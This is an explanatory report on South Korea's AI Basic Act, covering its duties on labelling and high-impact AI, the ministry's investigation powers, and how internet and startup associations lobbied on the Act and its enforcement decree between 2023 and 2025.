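# Korean internet industry lobbying on the AI Basic Act, 2023 to 2025

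## What does the AI Basic Act require, and which industry groups tried to change it?

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies that supply AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) drafts the detailed rules under the Act and enforces them. Between 2023 and 2025, associations of internet companies and startups first asked for such a law, then objected to some of its duties and asked the government to delay them.

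English-language writers also call the AI Basic Act the AI Framework Act. "Basic act" is the more literal translation, according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English version by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. South Korea was the first country to put a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a set of regulations into one statute, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a study by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

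The Act has more articles on promoting the AI industry than on regulating it. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents (2026), which includes amendments from January 2026, lists seventeen articles on industry growth, covering training data, data centres, startups and skilled staff. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten. The duties that companies later disputed are mostly in five of those ten, Articles 31 to 35. Article 40 gives the ministry power to investigate, and Article 43 sets out the fines.

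### Who and what the Act covers

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which either develop AI and provide it to others or offer products or services that run on a developer's AI. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim gives examples in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a client newsletter on the content industry. OpenAI is a developer, and so is Naver, the Korean search company, because of its HyperCLOVA model. Wrtn Technologies, which sells a writing service built on AI models, is in the second group. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is only a user and has no duties under the Act.

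That last boundary matters, and the statute does not settle it clearly. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who sits on the government's AI strategy council and has long criticized the Act, gives a recruitment example in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). A firm develops hiring software, a startup resells it, and an employer uses it to screen applicants. Under the European Union's AI Act, the employer has duties of its own and the law protects the applicant. Under MSIT's reading of the Korean Act, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the employer is the "user" whom they must protect. This reading mostly leaves out the applicant. It benefits companies that only use AI in their own business, but not startups that resell it.

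"High-impact AI" is the Korean counterpart of "high-risk AI" in EU law. A system has to meet two conditions to count. It must be capable of significantly affecting human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall in an area on the Act's list. CSET's translation gives ten named areas:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- healthcare systems
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
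- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh entry lets the government add more areas by decree. Hiring and lending are the obvious concerns for an internet company, and the eleventh entry makes planning hard because the list can grow.

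### What Articles 31 to 35 require

Article 31 imposes three separate duties. An operator whose product or service uses high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. An operator of generative AI must also mark the output as AI-generated. If an AI system produces sound, images or video that are hard to tell from the real thing, the operator must make their AI origin clear to users. For artistic or creative work, the operator may do this in a way that does not interfere with its exhibition or enjoyment.

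Summaries of these duties can mislead. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, says advance notice is required when a product "is developed using AI". In the translated article that Park reproduces, the notice concerns products that operate on AI, so a company whose programmers used an AI assistant to write an ordinary app does not have to give notice. Park also criticises the article itself. He attributes the overlap between the two labelling duties to a drafting error, and he points out that neither duty covers private individuals, who make most deepfakes.

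Article 32 requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. It covers systems whose training used at least 10 to the power of 26 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights. Park, writing in early 2026, knew of no Korean model that reached the computing threshold and of only a few American ones that probably did, so Article 32 applied to almost none of the companies discussed here.

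Under Article 33, an operator must check whether the AI in a product is high-impact before offering the product. If the operator is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which must answer. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft rules of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply.

The heaviest duties are in Article 34, and they apply only to high-impact AI. The operator must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
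- have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, with the explanation of results limited to what is technically feasible
- have a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that prove all of this

The government's AI council can add to the list. An operator that has already taken equivalent measures, as defined by decree, counts as having complied. The Asia Business Daily also reported that, under the draft decree, high-impact operators must publicly disclose their main measures, except for trade secrets. Article 34 itself does not require this disclosure.

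Under the weaker wording of Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact system could affect people's fundamental rights. Public bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had this impact assessment. A company that skips it risks losing a government contract, but Park notes that it does not face an order or a fine.

### Investigations and fines

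Article 40 allows the ministry to demand records from a company and to send officials to inspect its premises. The ministry can do so when it suspects a breach of the duties on labelling, the safety of very large systems or high-impact AI, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US-based policy group. If the officials confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct the practice.

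Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for them: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Article 36 requires foreign operators to appoint a representative if they exceed certain thresholds, such as an average of a million users in Korea.

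| Duty | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|
| Advance notice to users (Art. 31, para. 1) | A fine, with no order needed first |
| Domestic representative (Art. 36) | A fine, with no order needed first |
| Labels on AI output, including realistic sound, images and video (Art. 31, paras. 2 and 3) | An order; a fine only if the company ignores it |
| Safety of very large systems (Art. 32) | An order; a fine only if the company ignores it |
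| Risk management and the other high-impact measures (Art. 34) | An order; a fine only if the company ignores it |
| Checking whether a system is high-impact (Art. 33) | Not among the grounds for an investigation or a fine |
| Impact assessment (Art. 35) | No order and no fine |

A company faces a fine if it never told its users about the AI, but not just for putting out an unlabelled AI image. Skipping the check in Article 33 is also risky, because the company may be running a high-impact system without the measures in Article 34. For a firm of Naver's size, 30 million won is trivial, but an inspection or an order to halt a service could cost far more. This helps explain why companies cared about Article 40 as well as the fines.

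### The Act, the decree and the guidelines

A Korean act often sets out principles and leaves the details to lower-level rules. Only the National Assembly can change the act. The enforcement decree, a presidential decree that the responsible ministry drafts and puts out for public comment, ranks below the act but is also binding law. The minister then issues notices on technical matters, and the ministry publishes guidelines that explain how it interprets the rules and what it expects of companies. Guidelines matter in practice because the ministry that wrote them also conducts the investigations, but Park stresses that they do not bind the courts.

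The Assembly left many of the Act's details to be settled later. Article 31 leaves the method of notice and labelling, and some of the exceptions, to the decree, which also sets the computing threshold for Article 32. Under Article 34, the minister sets out the details of the high-impact measures in a notice, but may only "recommend" that operators follow them. Guidelines can also narrow a duty considerably. The Act lists hiring among the high-impact areas without qualification, but according to Park, the ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring.

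A later amendment also left details to the ministry. The Assembly added a definition of people who have difficulty using AI products and services, whose views the government must hear when it makes policy. In a draft decree of May 2026, the ministry proposed adding jobseekers, farmers and fishers, among others, to that group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

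An industry association needs a majority in the Assembly to remove the labelling duty, but it can have an invisible watermark accepted as a label by persuading the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). MSIT released its first drafts of the decree, notices and guidelines in September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, and took formal comments on the decree from 12 November to 22 December. The final versions appeared in January 2026, within a day or so of the Act's entry into force. Most of the lobbying took place in those few months and targeted the decree, notices and guidelines.

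### Postponement and grace period

Companies that wanted more time could ask for a postponement or a grace period. A postponement changes the law so that certain duties do not yet apply. Had the Assembly postponed Article 34, a maker of hiring software would not have had to write a risk plan before the new date, and the ministry would have had no breach to investigate. Under a grace period, the company must still write the plan and breaks the law if it does not, but the ministry generally does not fine it. The ministry can grant a grace period without a vote in the Assembly, but this gives companies less certainty because it depends on the ministry choosing not to impose fines.

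The government refused a postponement but granted a grace period. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT said this period would last at least one year and cover administrative fines. Press reports blurred the difference, as when Digital Today ran the news under a heading about the government deferring "regulation". The ministry's own use of the term is also confusing. *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), its press release on the passage of the Act, uses "grace period" for a different period, the year between enactment and entry into force, when no duty applied to anyone.

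### The associations

The Korea Internet Corporations Association (KICA, or 인기협 in Korean) was founded in 2000 and represents the large internet companies. Its members include Naver, the messaging company Kakao, the online retailer Coupang, Google Korea and Meta. Some of these are direct rivals. Park cites estimates that Naver had 63 percent of the Korean search market in 2025 and Google had 30 percent. KICA's positions therefore have to suit both Korean platforms and their American competitors. Park describes Naver and Kakao as ambivalent about the Act because they liked its support for industry but worried about the duties it imposed.

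The Korea Startup Forum (코스포), founded in 2016, is also a membership association, but its members are startups. Many startups build services on other firms' models, which makes them operators that resell or adapt AI, and they have few staff to spare for compliance.

Startup Alliance (스타트업얼라이언스), despite its similar name, is a support organisation with no members to represent. It was launched in 2014 with backing from Naver. Its main contribution to the debate was evidence from a survey of AI startups and a December 2025 report on how they were coping with the Act. The survey contains startups' own answers rather than the position of an association they had joined. The link to Naver is relevant when Startup Alliance and KICA agree.

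Three other groups appear less often. KOSA is the trade association of the Korean software industry. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents software companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, before governments around the world. It commented on the Korean drafts in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade body for technology companies, also commented on the draft decree (CCIA (2025)). Google and Meta belong to both CCIA and KICA, so each could make its case to the ministry through a Korean association and an American one.

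## How did the industry go from asking for an AI law to objecting to it?

The first AI bill to advance in the National Assembly gave companies little to object to. In February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved a text that merged seven bills and had MSIT's support, according to *TMT*, a guide from the law-firm directory Legal 500. Under the bill, companies could develop AI without government approval, and the state would draw up a national AI plan and set up an AI committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, which dates the vote to 14 February. The bill also contained ethical principles and some requirements for "high-risk" AI, the term that later became "high-impact". Its best-known principle was "allow first, regulate later", under which new products could go on the market and the government would deal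 with problems as they appeared.

### What industry and civic groups made of the 2023 bill

BSA (2023) commented on the plans on 13 February, the day before the subcommittee's vote. It expected the merged text to be based on a bill by the lawmaker Yoon Doo-hyun. It asked for clearer duties and did not ask the Assembly to drop the bill. BSA argued that a system should count as high-risk only if it was used in a listed area and could do direct and substantial harm. Otherwise, a power company's payroll software might qualify just because energy was on the list. Yoon's bill already mentioned both the list and a serious effect on people, so BSA was partly asking for tighter wording.

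BSA's other main request was to separate AI developers from companies that adopt and use AI, which the bill put into one category. BSA wanted the distinction because a developer often cannot know how its customers will train or use a system. It therefore supported requiring the company that offers a high-risk product, not the developer behind it, to tell users about the AI. Many of BSA's members sell software to other businesses, so this arrangement suited them. BSA also preferred impact assessments to rigid certification. Because BSA is a global association, its comments are not evidence of what Korean internet companies or startups wanted.

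Korean civic groups opposed the bill because it did little to regulate AI. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, explained their position in an article for APC, an international network of such groups. He wrote that the bill had no duties or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedies for people whom AI harmed. Yoon's version did require companies to tell users about high-risk AI.

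Oh also gave examples of harm that had already occurred, two of them involving members of KICA. The competition regulator had fined Naver in 2020 for manipulating its shopping search to favour its own products, and in February 2023 it fined Kakao for adjusting its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favour its own taxis. The civic groups did want a law, and discussed their own draft at a forum in November 2023.

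According to Oh, Korean industry opposed AI regulation and argued that the EU was regulating only because it had fallen behind. He didn't name any company or association that had said this, so his account is best read as an opponent's summary.

### Why the industry regretted the bill's expiry

The merged bill never reached a final vote and expired when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, said that lawmakers had focused on "permit first, regulate later", and that worries about generative AI and deepfakes then kept the bill from passing. Andrews quotes Min in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, an article for the privacy association IAPP.

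The expiry disappointed people in the industry, according to *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* in Asia Economy, the Korean newspaper that publishes The Asia Business Daily in English. An unnamed industry source told the paper that companies needed a legal foundation before they could commercialise AI. If later rules forced a service to shut down, the source said, the company's survival would be at stake. This is an argument for settling the rules early, and it fits poorly with "regulate later".

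The source could have been from a large platform, a startup or an association. A short search of Korean-language sources found no statement on the bill by KICA or the Korea Startup Forum from 2023, or from 2024 before the Act passed, so the regret expressed in May 2024 cannot be attributed to either of them. They may have spoken to lawmakers in private, or published something that is now hard to find.

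### The second attempt

The next Assembly had to start again. Of the seven lawmakers who had proposed the old bill, only Min Hyung-bae of the Democratic Party won a seat in the new Assembly. By September 2024, lawmakers had proposed ten new AI bills. The ruling People Power Party put promoting the industry first, while the opposition Democratic Party gave more weight to safety, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*.

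At that hearing, on 24 September, Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research and later the minister responsible for the Act, argued for light regulation. He wanted a minimal set of standards, which the Assembly could amend as public discussion went on. According to Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, Bae said that many companies already followed their own ethical principles. LG, for example, had a "red team" to look for weaknesses in its models and reviewed its data for copyright and privacy problems. He argued that companies had to do this work because their survival depended on customers' trust. He wanted regulation to target misuse of AI, not the technology itself. Bae was speaking from one company's experience, and an association might have argued differently.

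Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor and deputy director at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a large civic group, wanted a law with effective enforcement. He said the bills did not make clear who had to comply, what they had to do, or where people affected by AI could complain. He also pointed out that Korea still had no independent supervisor, although the National Human Rights Commission had recommended one. Bae's argument depends on companies having enough reason to police themselves. That is plausible for a chatbot that customers can abandon, but much less so for hiring software, because the applicants it rejects are not the customers.

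Many participants supported a short law with the details left for later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the act to contain only basic principles, with separate rules for each sector. He also asked for exceptions that AI companies would have welcomed, including one that would let them train models on copyrighted works without consent if they paid a low but reasonable amount afterwards.

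### What companies could already see in the bills

Five weeks after the hearing, PSPD, Jinbonet and two other civic groups compared the eleven bills then before the Assembly in a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). The groups criticized the bills as weak, but their comparison shows that the bills already contained much of the later Act. Eight of the eleven had similar duties for high-risk AI. The version the groups quote, from a bill by Jeong Jeom-sik of the ruling party, required almost the same measures as Article 34 of the Act. Six bills also required notices and labels for generative AI.

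The bills already contained the duties that companies later disputed, and Jeong's bill shows that these were not just an opposition idea. None of the bills set a penalty for breaking the high-risk duties. Three let the minister recommend compliance, which the civic groups thought would achieve little. MSIT replied that penalties needed a social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions did not need one too.

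Two of the eleven bills, one from each main party, still contained "allow first, regulate later". The civic groups said the previous Assembly had already deleted this principle after they objected to it, but Asia Economy reported in May 2024 that the expiring bill contained it. The two accounts may refer to different drafts.

Only one bill, by Kwon Chil-seung of the Democratic Party, would have banned any kind of AI, and it left what to ban entirely to a presidential decree. The EU's law itself bans certain practices, such as social scoring. The civic groups argued that if the state waits until companies have built a product, the companies will resist a ban and the money they spent on development will be wasted. A company might have accepted this argument for early bans.

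Several bills provided for an AI promotion association or private AI ethics committees. The groups also warned in their opinion that such bodies could become business lobbies with a basis in law.

### 21 November 2024

On 13 November, the policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed to go ahead with an AI law. Eight days later, the subcommittee merged nineteen bills into one. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

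The merged bill had no list of prohibited AI. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* attributes the omission to the industry's concern about excessive regulation. This may be right, but the article names no company or association and does not explain how the concern reached the lawmakers. At the end of October, only one bill in eleven contained a ban, so the subcommittee might have left it out without any lobbying.

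The duties on high-impact AI stayed in the bill. On the same day, MSIT added Article 40, which lets it demand records and inspect companies' premises. According to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, the ministry told lawmakers that it needed this power for matters such as deepfake crimes, and they passed the clause without much discussion. But Article 40 also covers duties that have little to do with deepfakes, and it does not apply to the private individuals who make most deepfakes.

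The subcommittee had little time for such questions. Its five-hour meeting also covered a contentious law on mobile phone subsidies and a digital inclusion bill. The committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the head of KBS, the public broadcaster, and some lawmakers' offices prepared for the subcommittee overnight. The paper identifies only one earlier discussion of the AI bills by lawmakers from both sides, on 3 September. The EU, by comparison, took more than two and a half years to go from the European Commission's proposal to a political agreement on its AI Act.

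Speaking anonymously, an aide to a committee member told Asia Economy that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants", and called this a very strong regulation that contradicted the purpose of a law meant to promote the industry. Civic groups, by contrast, criticised the Assembly for leaving out sanctions on AI that harms human dignity, peace and safety. PSPD also complained on 22 November that one or two closed reviews could hardly have been enough.

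The aide's objection is close to what companies later said about Article 40, but it came from inside the Assembly, not from an industry association. The clause made duties that most of the bills had shared more burdensome for companies. For example, a risk management plan is a modest burden if the ministry can only recommend it, but a larger one if officials can come and ask to see it.

### The December votes

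The full committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 November, according to *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Yulchon. The bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which took it up on 17 December. By then, President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared and withdrawn martial law, and the Assembly had impeached him.

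In the Judiciary Committee, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the investigation power in Article 40. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that he said the power had not been in the original bills and that adding new content like this was not a good way to legislate. The committee approved the bill with the article in place.

The committee also discussed two other disputes. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party questioned the exemption for AI used in defence and national security. He pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial law crisis, and asked whether the exemption could cover such uses. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that separate laws could deal with defence. An official from the culture ministry then asked that the bill require generative AI companies to disclose a list of their training data.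 Yoo said that the acting president, Han Duck-soo, had settled the matter that morning and that the official had gone outside the proper hierarchy. The requirement stayed out of the bill. This spared AI developers a real burden, but the committee heard a disagreement between ministries, and the discussion did not show what part companies had played in it.

Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported mixed industry reactions that day, though it quoted no industry association. An unnamed industry official said there was little disagreement because the bill contained only basics, but that companies would react badly if follow-up policies turned into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, wanted the bill to pass quickly, followed by detailed work on training data and copyright. He also suggested subsidies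 and research programmes that tolerate failure. An unnamed official at another startup wanted national standards for reliability and a certification system, which is more than BSA had been willing to accept in 2023.

On 26 December the Assembly passed the Act, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour. In a second article for APC, Oh wrote that both parties had sided with technology companies and that nobody in the Assembly had fought for citizens' safety. His complaints included the missing bans, weak penalties, the defence exemption and the lack of remedies for people affected by AI.

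In a paper dated 31 December, five days after the vote, KICA's research institute criticised the Act as a promotion law that blocks industry, according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. It is unclear how far this was a change of mind, because the people who had asked for a law were mostly unnamed sources and individual executives, and KICA may have had doubts all along.

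## Which duties did the associations object to, and what did the decree change?

KICA's research institute wanted the Assembly to amend the Act almost as soon as it had passed. *Promotion Laws That Block Industry*, the institute's paper of 31 December 2024, argued that companies could not tell which systems were high-impact and that the transparency duties would take too much time and money. It also objected that the ministry could investigate a company on the basis of a complaint alone. According to Asia Economy, the institute also wanted more technical and financial support, and complained that Korea had followed the EU's restrictive model while the United States and Japan left companies more freedom.

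The institute overstated part of the burden when it listed advance impact assessments among the processes that would delay new products, because a company can skip them without facing a fine.

The industry turned to the decree because the ministry still had to write it, whereas amending the Act would have taken another vote. KICA's chairman, Park Sung-ho, raised all three objections at an Assembly committee hearing on 25 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Startups raised two of them, on labelling and investigations, at a meeting with the ministry in April. Neither KICA nor the Korea Startup Forum appears to have published written comments on the decree. The most detailed proposed wording comes from CCIA, a Washington trade body that shares some members with KICA but does not speak for it.

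### How the ministry drafted the decree

The ministry planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that date and presented a first draft of 34 articles on 8 September, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. A ministry official said that a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the rules and that the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, which reports these figures, does not name the experts or their employers, and the figures do not show how much of the consultation was with industry.

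On 17 September the ministry added drafts of two notices and five guidelines. CCIA said the guidelines ran to 400 pages. A revised decree followed on 12 November, and the ministry said the revised version reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. According to Digital Policy Alert, the president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect.

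### What counts as high-impact AI

KICA's institute objected that the Act has no specific standard for a "significant impact" on life, safety or fundamental rights. So a developer cannot judge early on whether the rules will apply. For example, a team building software that scores written text may not know yet whether customers will use it on marketing copy or on job applications. Of these two uses, only scoring job applications is on the Act's list.

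Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had asked in 2024 for an act with only basic principles, also criticised the uncertainty at the February hearing. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a short act leaves its terms for someone else to define. Park Sung-ho instead feared that companies could not react quickly enough if the ministry settled the definition through lower-level rules and case-by-case interpretation. But someone had to set the standards that KICA's institute found missing, and a statute is slower to change than a decree.

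The best reply to KICA is that no formula can cover both a nuclear plant and a loan decision. A single law may be able to offer only a general test and a procedure for asking the ministry about a particular system. Vague rules also hurt others besides companies. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes.

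CCIA asked for three changes to the September draft:

- A system should count as high-impact only if the company provides it "with the intent" that customers use it in a listed area.
- The ministry should answer faster when a system is clearly unlikely to be high-impact.
- A company that launches on a reasonable judgment while it waits for an answer should not be liable if the ministry later disagrees.

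The third request is the most convincing. The draft gave the ministry 30 days to reply and allowed a 30-day extension. A company that disputed the answer could wait another 30 days, which is a long time for a startup with a finished product. The intent test is weaker, because a supplier could prohibit using its product for hiring in the terms of use while knowing that employers were buying it for that purpose.

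Under its drafts, the ministry would consider the area of use, the severity and frequency of the risks, their effect on fundamental rights and sector-specific features. An expert panel would advise, but the government would decide, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In November the ministry kept the 30-day deadline for replying and the single extension, and required itself to give written reasons for an extension, according to its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

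Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, describes the final guideline's two-step test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). The company first checks whether the system's use is on the Act's list. It then weighs how serious the effect could be, including what happens if the system fails and how far a person really takes part in the decision. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs does not qualify as high-impact, but software that ranks applicants may, even if a manager signs off on the result, because a manager who copies the ranking has not really decided anything. Sangchul Park, the law professor, reads the guideline more narrowly, as covering only fully automated hiring. Their disagreement over such a common product supports KICA's complaint.

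The final rules are clearer about who has the high-impact duties. CCIA had asked that a company which substantially changes a general-purpose model for a high-impact use take on the developer's responsibilities, and under the guideline it does. In *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026), Lee gives the example of a firm that trains a general language model on its own data to turn it into a loan-screening model. A firm that only adds prompts and a search of its own documents probably does not become a developer.

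The decree also spares companies some duplicate work. If a developer has put the risk, explanation and user-protection measures in place, a company that builds on its system counts as having done so too, unless it significantly changes the system's functions. That company still has to supervise the system and keep its own records. It must also be able to prove what the developer did, but the developer only has to "endeavor" to cooperate. Lee advises companies to secure the documents by contract, which a small startup may find difficult with a large model supplier.

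Andrew Eichen, an American lawyer, wrote in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the decree and guidelines went "a long way" towards explaining the Act. But companies still had questions, and by September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online, 117 of them about high-impact AI, according to the newspaper ETNews. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the paper that the criteria should be in binding law so that companies could predict the outcome. The ministry had begun revising the guideline by then. It was aiming for January 2027, or the first half of that year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun.

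### Who has to label AI output

At the February hearing, Park Sung-ho said the Act made it hard to guarantee broad exemptions from notices and labels, and he asked the ministry to write exemptions into the decree. The newspaper's account does not specify which uses he wanted to exempt.

The ministry's drafts exempted AI that a company uses only for internal work, and services where the use of AI is obvious. The minister could add exemptions by notice. Companies could give advance notice in a contract, a manual or on screen, and could mark output in a form that people or machines can read. Lee Kwang-wook, also of Hwawoo, writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that the final rules include both exemptions and the choice of formats.

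A company that hides a machine-readable label in a file's metadata must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics told ETNews that this requirement makes invisible labels almost pointless in practice. It is still sensible, because viewers learn nothing from a label that only software can detect.

Companies disagreed more about who should do the labelling. CCIA wanted the duty to fall only on companies that build services on a model, because the model's developer often cannot see how its customers present the output. The startups at the April meeting wanted to move the duty further along, to the service provider closest to the end user. Both proposals would have moved the duty from a supplier to its customers. CCIA also wanted one clear label to satisfy all the labelling rules, and compliance with equivalent foreign rules to count in Korea.

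There is a good technical argument against both. An unnamed lawyer told ETNews that the company that develops the model is the one that can build in an invisible watermark, so giving it the duty would be more efficient. CCIA's point holds for visible labels, which depend on how a service presents its output.

### The film producer who removes the label

A startup representative at the April meeting described a startup that sells AI video editing to a film production company. The startup labels its output, and the film company removes the label before showing the film. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports the example without naming the speaker.

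Under the Act, the startup is an operator and the producer is its user. The startup must tell the producer that the service runs on AI and must mark the video. The representative said the producer might have no duty to tell the audience, and that the startup would remain fully liable after the producer removed the mark. The first point follows from the Act's definitions. The second is less certain, because Article 31 requires the operator to label the output but sets no clear rule on who must keep the label in place. Even if the representative is right, the startup would first face an order, not a fine.

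The startups' proposal would make the producer responsible, at least if "closest to the end user" means closest to the audience. The startup would no longer be responsible for a label that its customer had deleted. But if the film appears on a streaming service, the service is closer to the audience than the producer is. The Act also puts duties only on operators, so the ministry probably could not have extended them to a film company by decree.

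The final guideline is worded much like the startups' proposal but has a different result. It places the duty on the last operator to provide the AI product to a user. A producer who distributes a film with AI-generated effects counts as a user, because the audience receives a film and not an AI product. Lee Keun-woo compares the producer to a bakery, which does not become an oven company by selling bread. A startup that supplies AI-generated video to the producer must therefore notify the producer and label the video. The producer can then remove the label without breaching Article 31, and nobody has to tell the audience that the film contains AI-generated effects.

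The startup seems to be safe if it labelled the video on delivery, though Lee does not discuss removed labels and the guideline does not bind a court. The startups gained a clearer point at which their own responsibility ends, but not a duty on customers to keep the label.

The same distinction applies to games. Jeong Ho-seon of Hwawoo told a panel, which iNews24 covered in August 2026, that a studio using an AI tool to draw its artwork is a user, but becomes an operator if it puts AI characters into the game for players to talk to. Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out in November 2026 that social networks and streaming services have no clear duty to keep labels in place, and argued for a separate law to give them one, according to ZDNet Korea.

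### The 2026 proposals on labelling

Lawmakers proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to the news site iNews24 (*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, 2026). Two would change the labelling rules.

A bill from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would exempt AI from labeling if it only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. He argues that concealing AI should remain impossible but that ordinary retouching should not need a label. Films and other "cultural products" would still need one, in the least intrusive form, ZDNet Korea reported.

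The bill would help the video-editing startup if the startup only corrected colours, but the exemption could also be too broad. The reported examples of simple editing include generating a background, which can change where viewers think a scene was filmed. Either ground for exemption is enough, so a company could argue that a generated background is standard editing even if it changes the meaning.

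Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would require developers to add a machine-readable mark, and companies that build services on their models to add a label that users can recognise. Digital Policy Alert lists a bill of this kind, introduced on 27 July, as under deliberation. This division fits the technical arguments better than CCIA's proposal, since each company would do the part it can do. In the film example, a hidden mark might also survive when the producer removes the visible one. The producer would still have no duty unless another change made it an operator.

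Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화*, reported similar demands after new EU guidance on transparency in August 2026. These called for Korea to define separate responsibilities for developing, operating and distributing AI, and to make its exemptions more specific.

### Investigations on a complaint

Under Article 40, the ministry may inspect a company after receiving a report or complaint, or when it suspects a breach itself. KICA's institute argued that this threshold was far lower than in other laws. The concern was that a competitor could file a false report and bring officials into a rival's office. Park Sung-ho acknowledged that the ministry had promised to use the power as little as possible, but asked it to make sure companies' rights were protected.

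At the April meeting, a startup representative said that a malicious complaint would force a small firm to divert staff from their work. For a firm without a legal team, the representative said, an investigation "could destroy a startup in an instant". That is surely an exaggeration in most cases, but the firm does bear the burden before anyone has established a breach, and that burden is much heavier for a company of ten people than for Naver.

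The argument for the power is that outsiders can rarely prove what an AI system did. A rejected job applicant cannot see the software's records, yet a complaint may be the ministry's only way to learn of a problem. If complainants had to bring proof first, the ministry would mostly hear about breaches visible from outside, such as missing labels.

The ministry told the April meeting that the decree might allow exceptions. Participants replied that without criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked. In September the ministry named two exceptions. It could skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials. It said that existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions would guide both judgments. The November draft included both exceptions and described the second as complaints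 made for "improper purposes".

Only the second exception, for complaints made for personal gain, addresses the startups' fear. The first spares a company an inspection, but the ministry could still issue an order based on the evidence it already has. The second also leaves the decision with the ministry, and "personal gain" is a poor test of whether a complaint is worth pursuing. A rival who stands to gain may be telling the truth, and a strict official could dismiss a rejected applicant's complaint because the applicant hopes for compensation. The ministry suspended investigations along with fines when the Act took effect, so the exceptions have hardly been tested in practice.

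### Did the rules become too narrow?

Companies asked for exemptions, but civic groups thought the ministry had already excluded too much. Sangeun Lee (2025) of the newspaper Hankyung reported that critics called the regulation in the November draft "virtually non-existent". The ministry had not used its power to add areas to the high-impact list, and its criteria for a significant impact covered only a few specific cases.

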